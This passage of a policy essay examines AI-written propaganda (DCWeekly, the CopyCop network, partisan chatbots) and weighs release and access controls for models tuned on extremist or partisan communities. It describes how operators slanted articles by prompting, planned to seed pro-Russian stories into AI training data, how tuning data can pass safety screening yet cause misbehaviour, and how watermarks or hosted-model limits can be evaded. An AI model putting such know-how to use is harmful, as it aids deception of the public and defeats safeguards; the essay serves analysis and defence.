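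The operators surrounded these stories with ordinary news to make DCWeekly look real. Until September 20, 2023, they copied that news almost unchanged, largely from the right-wing site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state channel RT. Then they began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles, many of them from Fox News and Russian state media. Researchers could date the switch because the operators published some of the model's notes by mistake. One note included the name GPT-3, and another described the article as favouring Republicans and Trump, in line with the context supplied. This is clear evidence that the operators used prompting to slant the articles.

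*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) used the switch as a natural experiment, with 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its level in earlier, busier months. This is a cautious comparison because it leaves out a two-month lull just before the switch. But the study had no similar site for comparison, so new staff or money could explain part of the increase.

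Propagandists had never found it hard to publish in volume. DCWeekly averaged about 660 articles a week over the eight months. Russia's Internet Research Agency, a troll farm with a team of 400, published almost 1,000 pieces a week at its height in 2016, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. Its memes, comments and fake personas took more work than copied articles. GPT-3 helped DCWeekly's operators more by letting them use sources that didn't already have the right slant than by increasing their output, because it could rewrite a mainstream report in a cynical tone or translate a Russian one. They also had it score articles for importance, presumably to help choose what to publish.

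The evidence that the site's range of topics widened is weaker than it looks. Wack and colleagues used a program that treats each article as a mixture of 28 topics, then calculated the entropy of each mixture:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is a topic's share of the article. H is zero for an article on a single topic and rises as the shares become more even. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of 55%, though the paper calls it almost a doubling. The larger problem is that the average measures how mixed each article is, not how varied the site is. A site that ran 28 articles, each entirely about a different topic, would score zero. The longer list of sources is better evidence.

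Wack and colleagues tested persuasiveness by surveying 880 American adults, using ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period. Articles from both periods substantially raised agreement with their main claims. The copied articles did slightly better, but the difference was not significant. Ratings of the site's credibility differed by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1 (p = 0.513), so a true difference of more than about 0.05 is unlikely. The result agrees with *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024), whose measure the survey largely replicated.

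Ten articles per period is a small sample, and agreement straight after reading may fade. Still, the copied articles came from practised partisan writers, and an untuned model from 2023 was roughly as persuasive as they were.

### CopyCop's websites and its model

The fullest account of the operation behind DCWeekly, known as CopyCop or Storm-1516, is *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) by Recorded Future, a company that sells intelligence on online threats. The company estimates that CopyCop set up over 300 sites in 2025, including 94 aimed at Germany's election. At least 141 posed as French news outlets. Others imitated American local papers, a separatist movement in Alberta and a fact-checking organisation that published in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili.

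Recorded Future thinks it very likely that John Mark Dougan, a former American sheriff's deputy living in Russia, runs the sites. It says he has support from the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank, and from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Dougan, the reported owner of DCWeekly, denied in 2024 that a group of his new sites belonged to a Russian operation (Recorded Future, 2024).

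CopyCop uses its language model mainly to produce background content. Of 35 new sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried the network's own invented stories or attracted any mention on social media. The other 29 republished news that a model had almost certainly rewritten, and the operators could keep these sites in reserve.

There is good evidence that Dougan runs models on his own machines. Recorded Future found a login page for a chat interface on infrastructure tied to him. In an interview with French television, he showed a script that restarts a program for running models locally and said he did not rely on commercial services.

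The model is probably an uncensored Llama 3, but this is less certain. The Washington Post had reported this in 2024, and Dougan himself has spoken of an "uncensored" version of Llama. Recorded Future then tried to identify the exact version. A passage left in one article gave the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2023, close to the March 2023 cutoff that Meta gives for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3. The company then picked the two most popular uncensored versions. But the cutoff dates in models' output are often wrong, and popularity is weak evidence of which version Dougan downloaded. Recorded Future also calls the model Llama 3 in some places and Llama 3.1 in others. Llama 3 fits better, because Meta gives Llama 3.1 a cutoff of December 2023.

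### The request to TASS

The evidence for tuning comes from what Dougan said at a round table in Moscow in January 2025. He complained that there were no very good models for amplifying Russian news and wanted to train some "from the Russian perspective". He also said he had asked TASS, the state news agency, for access to its articles so that he could fine-tune models originally trained in the West.

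This shows that he wanted a tuned model. For CopyCop's articles to come from one, somebody would have had to obtain the texts, complete the training and use the model. If each step had a 70% chance given the one before (an invented figure), all three would have a 34% chance. The true chance could be much higher, since tuning is cheap and Dougan could have copied articles from the agency's website without permission. It could be lower, because people who sell their services to a government tend to exaggerate their plans.

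Recorded Future's later web post, *Inside the CopyCop Playbook*, describes the models as "fine-tuned on Russian state media sources". It gives no new evidence, so anyone who cites it as confirmation is citing Dougan's remark secondhand.

According to the Washington Post and the US Treasury, the GRU helped pay for Dougan's model servers. That claim is better supported than the claim about tuning, but it doesn't show what kind of model the servers run.

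### Notes left in the articles

CopyCop's operators, like DCWeekly's, left the model's replies to their prompts in published text. An "exclusive" on one of the American sites, about a supposed Russian plan to retaliate for a Ukrainian drone attack, ended with a note that the tone was objective and factual. Text on another site included a statement that the model could not interact with external websites and would rely on its existing knowledge. A third passage included a note that the source text was unclear and a request for more context.

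JSON, a format for passing text between programs, appears in several of these notes. The operators evidently wanted each article in labelled fields that their software could post automatically, but the model sometimes returned a conversation instead.

Recorded Future blames the uncensoring, which can make a model worse at following instructions. That may be part of the explanation, and small models also fail at this more often than large ones. But DCWeekly published similar notes when it used a commercial model with its safeguards in place. In both cases, the notes were published because nobody read the articles before they went online.

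The notes are also weak evidence that the model wasn't tuned. A model trained heavily on raw news copy should still write in the style of a news agency when it goes wrong, but CopyCop's model produced text describing itself as a helpful AI chatbot. A lightly tuned model could still do this. The example with a known date is also from February 2025, only weeks after the round table, so the operators may have tuned a model later.

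### What came out in 2026

In November 2026, hackers published data from Dougan's devices. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation "Storm-1516"* (Hock, 2026) reports that the data confirms funding by the Center for Geopolitical Expertise. Yuri Khoroshevsky, an associate whom earlier press reports place in a GRU unit responsible for sabotage, regularly sent Dougan proof of payment for his fake websites in 2022 and 2023. These payments strengthen the link to the GRU, but they came before Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, so they are not direct evidence of who paid to run it.

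The data also contains a simulation of the program Dougan wrote to spread articles in bulk using AI, according to Bernhard (2026) in *"Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront"*. Such a program could work with a prompted, uncensored or tuned model. Bernhard and Hock's outlet, CORRECTIV, checked samples against other records, and one person confirmed sending Dougan an email that appears in the data.

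*Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026), which draws on the same messages, describes Dougan as broke by 2026, complaining about internet censorship and threatening to move to Belarus. If someone with so little money could keep hundreds of websites supplied with articles, the articles must cost very little.

The network's most successful recent work was video rather than text. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Targets AI Investment in Armenia* (2026) describes three fake videos the network spread in June and July 2026 about an American-backed data centre in Armenia. The first, which imitated the technology site TechCrunch and warned of an earthquake, reached few people. The third posed as a threat from Iran's armed forces and had over 1.6 million views, more than 1.4 million of them from a single post.

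Two years earlier, Recorded Future (2024) had found that the network's new AI-written articles got little or no amplification on social media, and that people had probably written the stories aimed at particular targets. Another leak supports this: according to gnidaproject's *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, an official in Russia's Presidential Administration passed on reports about the network's campaigns. The reports mention 17 to 19 "counterparties" who spread the stories, and whose posts alone brought millions of views. The operators' success has depended on inventing a scandal and getting people with large followings to repeat it, and a better model for rewriting background articles wouldn't help with either.

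### Partisan chatbots

CopyCop hides who is behind its content, whereas Gab, a far-right social network, puts its name on its chatbot, Arya, so its users can guess the chatbot's politics. A partisan chatbot that is open about its origin is not an influence operation, though people can use its answers in one.

Arya's exposed instructions specified its positions on vaccines, climate change and the 2020 election as well as the Holocaust, which shows that Gab used prompting. The instructions also suggest that the underlying model did not already express those opinions reliably, because a model thoroughly tuned on Gab's posts would have needed fewer instructions. But Gab has not disclosed how it trained Arya, and a company can both tune and prompt a model.

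Enoch is harder to classify. Mike Adams, who runs Brighteon and the conspiracy site Natural News, promotes it as a model trained on material that mainstream developers leave out. If that is true, Enoch comes closest of the cases here to a community model in public use. But that is the seller's description, and a chatbot that searches a chosen library of articles before answering could give much the same impression without any tuning.

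Uncensored AI, a chatbot founded in Nebraska in 2023, advertises unfiltered information on controversial topics. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that conservative influencers with a combined 3.4 million followers had shared screenshots of the chatbot's false claims, including one that Israeli agents killed the activist Charlie Kirk. Thomas and Schumann report in *Uncensored AI* that when Euronews tested the chatbot in June 2026, it usually answered questions about Europe with conspiracy theories, often with expletives, and denied the Holocaust. It sometimes gave a more thoughtful answer to the same question.

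Its name is misleading if "uncensored" means only that a model rarely refuses. A model changed only to refuse less would normally say that the Holocaust happened, because nearly all its training data on the subject supports that answer. Either hidden instructions or further training must be pushing this one towards conspiracy theories. Its occasional sober answers fit both explanations, since a chatbot that picks its words partly at random will sometimes depart from its instructions or training.

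Testers could gather better evidence by asking about subjects an operator is unlikely to list in a prompt, such as workplace advice. Graham and colleagues found that tuning a model on economics shifted its opinions on unrelated subjects much more than prompting it with the same material did. A slant on every subject would therefore suggest tuning but not prove it, because an instruction to speak as a committed partisan could have a similar effect.

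### The operators' complaint about bias

The people who run these systems say they are correcting a bias. Dougan criticizes Western models for their Western outlook. Andrew Torba, Gab's founder, has argued since 2023 that Silicon Valley builds liberal opinions into its chatbots and that Christians should build their own.

This complaint is partly reasonable. Fabio Motoki and colleagues found that ChatGPT's answers in 2023 leaned towards the Democrats in the United States and the Labour Party in Britain. Developers choose which texts to filter and which answers to reward, and those choices reflect somebody's values. A conservative who finds a chatbot condescending about abortion or gun ownership can reasonably want an alternative, as he might want a different newspaper.

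The complaint doesn't justify how these chatbots handle facts. A model can lean left on taxation and still be right about what happened at Auschwitz. Dougan also wanted a model with a Russian outlook, not a neutral one, and he intended to publish its output on sites that posed as American or French. DCWeekly's record weakens his claim that he needed special training, because GPT-3 wrote articles criticizing American support for Ukraine when the site's operators prompted it to.

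### Campaigns run on ChatGPT

Other propagandists have kept using commercial models. In October 2026 OpenAI reported on a Russian operation it called Dark Clark, which targeted Argentina, Bolivia, Ecuador, Peru and other Latin American countries. The operators impersonated government officials, tricked schools into holding events that could serve anti-Ukrainian propaganda, and ran a fake research organisation. They used ChatGPT to translate and edit texts and to prepare reports for their superiors (Lautman, 2026, *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network*).

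The Iranian operators whom OpenAI exposed at the same time invented seven journalists. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The operators also used AI to write social media comments, which appeared to attract little attention.

Neither campaign needed a model that sounded like the regulars of a particular forum. An Iranian who wants to place an article in a foreign outlet needs competent journalistic prose, and a Russian who wants to fool a Peruvian school needs a formal letter in good Spanish. General models write both well. Only the comments might have benefited from a local voice. They were the part that failed, but comments from unknown accounts usually get little attention whoever writes them.

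Known cases give a poor idea of how common each method is. OpenAI can find only those propagandists who use its products, and a group that tunes a model on its own computer and checks the output may escape notice. CopyCop's use of its own model became easier to document because the operators published the model's mistakes and Dougan talked about his methods on television. The lack of confirmed tuning is therefore weaker evidence that tuning is rare than it would be if researchers could inspect a random sample of operations.

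### Why a prompt is often enough

In 2019, researchers at the security company FireEye tuned GPT-2 on tweets from the Internet Research Agency to see what automated trolls might write and how defenders could detect them. GPT-2 could not reliably follow instructions, so tuning was then the practical way to make it write like a troll. The test showed that this was possible but was not evidence that Russia had done it. A year later, McGuffie and Newhouse got similar results from GPT-3 by giving it a few sample posts instead of tuning it.

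One reason prompting works is that general models have already been trained on a good deal of extremist writing. *Beyond the pale* (Nikolaev and Mattheis, August 2026) estimated how much, using 200,000 documents drawn at random from Dolma, an open collection of English text used to train the OLMo models. A language model picked out the documents that met a definition of extremism, and a second model, GPT-4o mini, checked them. Mattheis, an expert on extremist speech, then read 30 of the documents that passed both stages. She judged ten to be extremist and six to be hate speech without an extremist narrative.

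About half of the documents that passed the automated stages were therefore genuine, or roughly 100 in the sample (1 in 2,000). At that rate, the approximately 5 billion documents in Dolma that are not computer code would include 2.5 million genuine ones. Nikolaev and Mattheis prefer an estimate of hundreds of thousands, to allow for a possible tenfold overcount.

They call the estimate a lower bound because nobody rechecked the documents that the first model had passed over, but it is not a firm one. Sixteen out of 30 is 53%, but with so few texts the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 70%. Counting only the ten extremist texts would lower the rate to about 1 in 3,000. The 30 texts included no jihadist propaganda, so the figure also doesn't show the large differences between movements.

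The estimate also doesn't show what a model does with such text. Nikolaev and Mattheis did not test any model's behaviour or compare models trained with and without these documents. Other developers filter their data differently, and later training teaches most chatbots not to write this way. A document count can't show that a model has learned any one group's voice. A movement that posts on open websites may appear in the data thousands of times, while a closed chat group may not appear at all.

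Propagandists may also try to add to this material. Wannenmacher (2026), in *Dougan-Leak*, describes plans in the leaked files to get pro-Russian content into AI systems' answers. Recorded Future says that CopyCop publishes thousands of stories a day. At 3,000 a day, it would produce about 1.1 million a year, or one for every 4,600 documents in a collection the size of Dolma. Far fewer would survive, because developers remove near-duplicates and low-quality sites, and publishing many articles doesn't prove that any model has absorbed them. If the plan worked, Dougan could influence other people's models without having to tune one.

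### What tuning could still add

The best argument that propagandists will take up tuning, especially to imitate closed groups, is CREST's point that each group has its own vocabulary. This doesn't apply to CopyCop, which imitates the style of local newspapers, because every general model can already write in that style.

A tuned model could also need shorter instructions. DCWeekly was exposed partly because its model repeated the slant it had been instructed to adopt, and a model already tuned to that slant would have less to repeat. The operator would still have to ask the model to rewrite an article, however, and that request produced most of CopyCop's stray notes.

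Whether fewer errors would save much money depends on whether anybody checks the work. If generating an article costs g, checking it costs c and a share u of the articles is usable, then

cost per usable article = (g + c) ÷ u

Suppose that generating an article costs one cent and having a person check it costs a dollar. If tuning raised the usable share from 80% to 90%, each usable article would cost $1.12 instead of $1.26. Without checking, the saving would be about a tenth of a cent. CopyCop apparently publishes whatever the model returns, so it would save almost nothing. A careful team trying to pass as members of a forum would save more and would also be the hardest kind of operation to discover.

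These figures are invented because no study of a real operation compares the methods. Wack and colleagues end by calling for research on preventing the misuse of open-source models, but DCWeekly used a commercial one, so their data cannot show what an open model would have added, let alone a tuned one. A useful experiment would give the same source articles to three versions of one base model: one prompted, one uncensored and prompted, and one tuned on the target group's posts. Consenting members of the group would judge the texts without knowing which version wrote each, and an editor would record how long each text took to correct. The results would provide an estimate of the marginal risk of releasing the tuned version.

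## Which release and access controls fit which model

Nobody has measured how much a tuned model adds over a prompted one, so builders have to choose controls without knowing this. A builder can restrict access to the training posts or the tuned weights, or keep the model on its own server and restrict its use. Companies that sell fine-tuning can check what their customers train, and platforms can act on the text the models produce.

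### Licensing the posts

The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre licenses ExtremeBB, a database of 53.5 million posts from 12 forums, including white supremacist, misogynist and harassment sites. *ExtremeBB* (Vu, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) says applicants must sign a formal agreement, use the posts only for research, get approval for every project from an ethics committee at their own institution, and make the results public. Carelessly publishing a model from which somebody could extract the posts breaches the agreement, just as publishing the posts would.

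About two-thirds of CommunityLM's answers to one set of prompts also appeared in its training tweets. So a well-meaning scholar who tuned a model the same way on ExtremeBB and uploaded the weights could easily breach the term about models.

De Kock and colleagues share their Stormfront and Incels posts, and the models they trained on them, only with verified researchers who request them and sign a memorandum requiring responsible use. They worry about toxic text, unjust profiling and pre-emptive prosecution. Checking that an applicant works at a real institution does little to prevent the last two, because they would most likely be carried out by a public agency, which would easily pass the check.

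A licence stops only people who can't collect the posts themselves, and a competent programmer usually can, because most of these forums are public. ExtremeBB holds 10.7 million posts from Stormfront, and de Kock and colleagues assembled 9.3 million from the same forum for their own dataset. A licence protects more when the original forum is gone. Vu and colleagues fully captured two forums that have since disappeared, so newcomers can no longer scrape them.

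Licensing disadvantages people without an institution, because a journalist or small charity has no ethics committee to approve even a good project. From 2020, the Centre gave access to 49 licensees in 16 research groups at 12 institutions. It also offers a web portal for academics who lack the technical skills to handle the data, according to *No Easy Way Out* (2023). A contract binds only the people who signed it, so if a licensee leaks the posts, the Centre has a claim against the licensee but not against anyone else who obtains a copy.

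### Gating the weights

A gate makes people identify themselves before they download a model. Hugging Face released its gate in a hurry during the dispute over GPT-4chan. Anyone who uploads a model there can now require visitors to log in, share their contact details and accept terms. The uploader can approve all requests automatically or review each one.

Automatic approval collects little more than an email address, so it deters only people who don't want to give one. Reviewing each request by hand is slow. If all 1,400 downloaders of GPT-4chan had applied, and each application had taken 20 minutes to check, the work would have filled almost 12 full-time weeks. A doctoral student who uploads a model as a side project won't do that. In KCramer's thread about GPT-4chan, Lauren Oakden-Rayner pointed to a filter that leaves most of the work to applicants. MIMIC, a medical database, requires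 applicants to pass a course in research ethics before they get access.

Gated access fails if one approved user uploads a copy of the model elsewhere, but builders can at least make leaks traceable. *Community-Cross-Instruct* needed only about 30 seconds for each LoRA run, so a builder could train a slightly different add-on for every recipient and compare a leaked copy with the originals. Identifying the leaker won't undo the leak, and a careful leaker could obscure the match by training the copy a little further. Still, recipients may take better care of a copy they know is traceable.

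Researchers who get through the gate keep nearly all the benefits of open weights, including the chance to examine the model's internals.

### The EU's one-third test

A builder who uploads a tuned model in Europe may also count as its provider under the AI Act. Providers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, though open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) said that someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is that the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

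Computation for training is roughly

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama on 2 billion tokens, roughly the size of all of ExtremeBB at 40 tokens a post, would take 6 × 8 billion × 2 billion, or about 10²⁰ operations. Meta trained the original on some 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. The threshold is a third of that, 2.4 × 10²³, or about 2,500 times what the tuning would take.

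If the modifier cannot know or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary model and a third of 10²⁵ for one classed as posing systemic risk. The tuning run would still need about 350 times more compute to reach the lower threshold. Even a builder who exceeded the threshold would have to document only the modification and the data used for it.

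The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the same one-third test and says modifiers become providers only in exceptional cases. The duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2, 2026. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), from the law firm Orrick, infers that duties below the threshold stay with the original provider unless the modifier puts the model on the market under his own name or trademark. Community models nearly always get a new name, so a cautious builder should publish a short description of the training data even below the threshold.

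The amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor guide to how far its opinions have moved. Graham and colleagues shifted GPT-4.1's politics with 200 short answers. The Commission accepts that few modifications meet its compute test at present and calls the test forward-looking, but community models are unlikely ever to meet it, because that would take 5 trillion tokens of text, more than any forum contains.

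### Hosting the model and logging its use

A builder can instead keep the weights private and let approved users send questions to a server. The server records who asked what, and the builder can filter the replies, limit their number and close accounts.

A daily limit on replies is very effective against flooding. Kilcher's bots wrote about 15,000 posts in a day. If a hosted model had allowed each user 200 replies a day, he would have needed 75 accounts. A limit does much less to stop someone who wants a few convincing posts or a copy of the model. *Community-Cross-Instruct* trained each political model on no more than about 300 questions and answers, so a user could collect that many replies in two days and tune a rough imitation at home. Someone reviewing the logs might notice this.

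Many users don't need the model to write anything. A moderator may need only the score Kilcher proposed, which measures how closely a comment resembles a forum's posts, and a server could return that score without offering text generation. A propagandist could still test drafts against the score but would have to write them without this model.

Hosting costs money for as long as the service runs, and a university may stop paying when the grant ends. Researchers also cannot inspect the weights, and they have to trust the host not to change the model during a study. The host should protect the logs and set a date for deleting them, because a list of a counsellor's questions about a client would be sensitive.

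### Screening what customers train

Companies that sell fine-tuning have more control than hosts of finished models because they see the data before training. They can reject a file, test the tuned model before the customer uses it, and switch it off later, since the customer never holds the weights.

Screening works best on openly violent or hateful text. The training data in the most relevant experiments, such as Graham and colleagues' dry answers on economics or the Zurich team's comments that had earned deltas, would probably have passed. Balcells Obeso and colleagues reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model behave harmfully. A company therefore has to test the tuned model as well as its data. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that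 the company's revised safety framework of April 2025 no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models.

OpenAI is phasing out most self-serve fine-tuning of its models. On May 7, 2026, it announced that it would restrict new self-serve tuning jobs from January 6, 2027. Active customers can train until that date, and existing tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base models, according to the company's notice as quoted in a customer's post, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*.

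This will affect researchers more than propagandists. Betley and colleagues, Graham and colleagues and the Zurich team all tuned OpenAI models, and Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained their reward model through the same service. Others will find it hard to repeat that work on newer versions, and the tuned models will eventually stop running. By contrast, Dougan already runs models on his own machines. Anyone who moves from a commercial service to open weights, for whatever reason, is also no longer subject to the service's screening.

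OpenAI's usage rules apply whether or not a customer tunes a model. The company prohibits political campaigning, lobbying and election interference. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, a party or a ballot measure. An OpenAI article on the same rules adds that implied advocacy counts and that the company can restrict violators' accounts.

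These rules are hard to apply to persuasion testing. A campaign that asks a model to react to a dozen slogans about the fuel duty is not producing messages at scale, but it plainly is if it then generates 5,000 versions of the winning slogan before a referendum on the duty. A group that only wants to press ministers might break the ban on lobbying instead. In April 2025, OpenAI also removed persuasion from the dangers its safety framework covers, so much now depends on the company noticing misuse after it starts, as it did with the Russian operators of Dark Clark.

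### Labels on machine-written text

By the time text reaches a platform, the earlier controls have failed or never applied. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026, requires two kinds of disclosure. Companies that provide text-generating systems must mark the output so that software can detect it. Organisations and professionals who use such systems must label text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Providers of systems already on the market have until December 2, 2026 to add the marks, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

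Marking text is harder than marking a picture. One well-known design divides the vocabulary in half at random and nudges the model towards words from one half. A detector then counts the favoured words. If *g* of a text's *n* words are favoured, the evidence for a mark is

z = (g − n/2) ÷ √(n/4)

Suppose the nudge raises the share of favoured words from 50% to 60%. A 1,000-word article would then score 6.3, which human text would almost never reach by chance. A 40-word forum post would score 1.3, and about one in ten human posts would score that high by chance. This kind of mark can therefore expose a fake news site, but it can expose a fake forum member only if the detector can pool many posts from the same account.

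*The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported that Anthropic had set out in August 2026 how it would mark Claude's text. But someone who runs an open-weight model can usually remove or ignore the code that adds such a mark.

Under the European Commission's (2026) guidelines, uploading open weights alone does not trigger these duties, because weights are a component and not a working system. Offering the same model through a chat window does, even if the software is free. The guidelines also treat a company that retrains an existing system and offers it under its own name as the provider of a new system, however little computation it used. So a company whose community model falls outside the one-third test may still have to tell users that they are talking to a machine.

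Labelling has several gaps:

- A private individual who uses AI for non-professional purposes has no duty to label. A YouTuber who regularly earns money from the activity would count as a professional.
- Text in a small, closed chat group is not "published", so a recruiter's messages there need no label.
- Published text needs no label if a competent person has reviewed its substance, including the facts, and somebody takes editorial responsibility. A spell-check is not enough.
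- Systems developed and used solely for scientific research fall outside the Act. Researchers may test whether people can tell a machine from a human without announcing the machine, although research ethics and data-protection law still apply.

The duties apply to foreign publishers who aim their text at Europeans. CopyCop's unreviewed French and German sites should therefore carry labels, but Dougan is unlikely to add them. Police forces need a law that explicitly authorises them to use undetected AI personas.

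Platforms that only carry other people's text have no labelling duty under the AI Act. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs online platforms, lists prominent marking as one way the largest platforms can reduce risks, but this covers misleading images, audio and video, not the text that a community model produces.

### Terrorist content and access to platform data

European rules on terrorist content apply to a text no matter who or what wrote it. Since June 7, 2022, a national authority has been able to order a hosting service to remove such content within one hour. The regulation exempts material published for research, education or journalism, or to counter terrorism, so a scholar can publish sample output in a genuine study. It also exempts private messaging services, so removal orders don't cover messages a recruiter sends to a teenager through them.

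A one-hour deadline is quick for a file that somebody has already reported, but it doesn't help anyone find the file in the first place. A model can also produce new versions faster than officials can issue orders.

Platform data could help by showing links that aren't visible in the text, such as fifty invented members who write in different styles but log in from the same machine. Since October 29, 2025, vetted researchers have been able to use the DSA to request non-public data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and study risks to European society. A separate provision covers public data and is also open to researchers from non-profit bodies.

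Few forums in this field are close to that size. According to de Kock and colleagues, 1,784 people posted on Stormfront in 2024 and 3,827 on Incels. Scholars can use the right of access to follow a group's propaganda onto a large social network, but they still depend on scraping or on collections such as ExtremeBB to study the forum itself.

### Working out what a release adds

Choosing among these controls requires an estimate of marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, designed a framework for estimating it. Their co-authors include Percy Liang, one of the two professors who circulated the statement against Kilcher. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps, which for a community model would run as follows:

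1. Specify the threat. "Bad people might use it" is too vague. "One person poses as fifty members of a forum to turn it against a candidate" is specific enough to study.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without the release. The same person could prompt a chatbot, run an uncensored model or hire writers.
3. Identify the defences that already work, such as moderators and checks on new accounts.
4. Produce evidence, or at least an analysis, of what the release adds.
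5. Work out how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

The steps fit into a simple sum. If *n* is the number of attempts at misuse in a year and *d* the share that defenders stop, with 0 for before the release and 1 for after, then

added successes = n₁(1 − d₁) − n₀(1 − d₀)

Suppose that 20 people a year already try to pose as members and moderators stop half of them, so 10 succeed. After an open release, 30 people try and moderators stop only 40%, because the imitations are better, so 18 succeed, 8 more than before. If a gated release held attempts to 22 and moderators still stopped 40%, it would add about 3 successes. These figures are invented. A builder has to find the real number of attempts and the share that moderators stop, both without a release and under each type of release.

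Kapoor and colleagues concluded that people often disagree about open models because they study different steps under different assumptions, as Kilcher and Kurenkov did in the dispute over GPT-4chan. They also found too little research to measure the marginal risk of open models properly. In November 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reported that most evaluations still did not compare models systematically with existing tools. It added that a comparison on release day is not enough, partly because later fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards.

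In GPT-2's staged release, each step looked small beside the previous one. To avoid this problem, a builder should compare a new community model with the tools that existed before the series began, as well as with the latest ones.

### Three imagined models

The table applies the six steps to models of three very different groups. The entries are judgements, since nobody has measured most of them.

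| Step | A party's supporters | A misogynist forum | A terrorist group's recruiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Fake supporters in online debates | Harassment, or drawing in boys, in the forum's own slang | Private messages that win over one person at a time |
| Risk without the release | Already high, as any good chatbot can play a partisan | Moderate, as a chatbot can learn much of the slang from sample posts | Limited by the recruiters' time and skill |
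| Existing defences | Checks on accounts | Moderators and classifiers, though not on the forum itself | Very few, because the messages are private |
| What release adds | Probably little | Some fluency, amount unknown | Possibly a lot |
| Difficulty of defence | About the same as now | Greater, if better slang hides fake accounts | Great |
| Main uncertainty | Whether the model can pick winning slogans | Whether members can tell tuned text from prompted text | Whether imitation recruits anybody |

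The model of party supporters should be released openly. Scholars, journalists and the party's own members could then check whether it misrepresents them, and withholding it would do little to protect voters. The builder should keep the training posts private, search the model's output for copies of them, and retrain if it repeats distinctive sentences. This recommendation assumes that the model is no better than a prompted chatbot at predicting which messages will persuade the party's voters. If a trial with real voters showed that it was much better, the builder should host the model instead of releasing it, and limit its use.

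A university should host the model of the misogynist forum and give access to vetted researchers, moderators and charities. Most moderators need only the model's score for a comment. A counselling charity needs to converse with the model, so it should get a small daily allowance, with a trainer present. Anyone able to scrape the forum could still build a similar model, but harassers could not download this one. The case for hosting assumes that text from the tuned model fools forum members more often than text from a prompted model does. If members could not tell the two apart, the builder could share the weights under an agreement like ExtremeBB's, though there would also be less reason to have tuned the model.

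Nobody should build a general-purpose imitation of the terrorist recruiters. Researchers should train a classifier on the recruiters' messages instead. These messages come from private conversations, so a base model has probably seen few of them, and tuning on them could add far more to what the model can do than tuning on posts from a famous forum. The EU's rules on labels and removal barely cover private messages. In Britain, holding such an imitation might already be a crime, even without the offence that Hall has proposed.

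That advice holds only if they can test the classifier without machine-written recruitment messages. If the classifier caught messages from human recruiters but there was good reason to think it missed machine-written ones, one authorised laboratory could tune a generator on an isolated computer and tell the platforms how many of its messages the classifier missed. The laboratory would delete the weights and the messages when the test ended.
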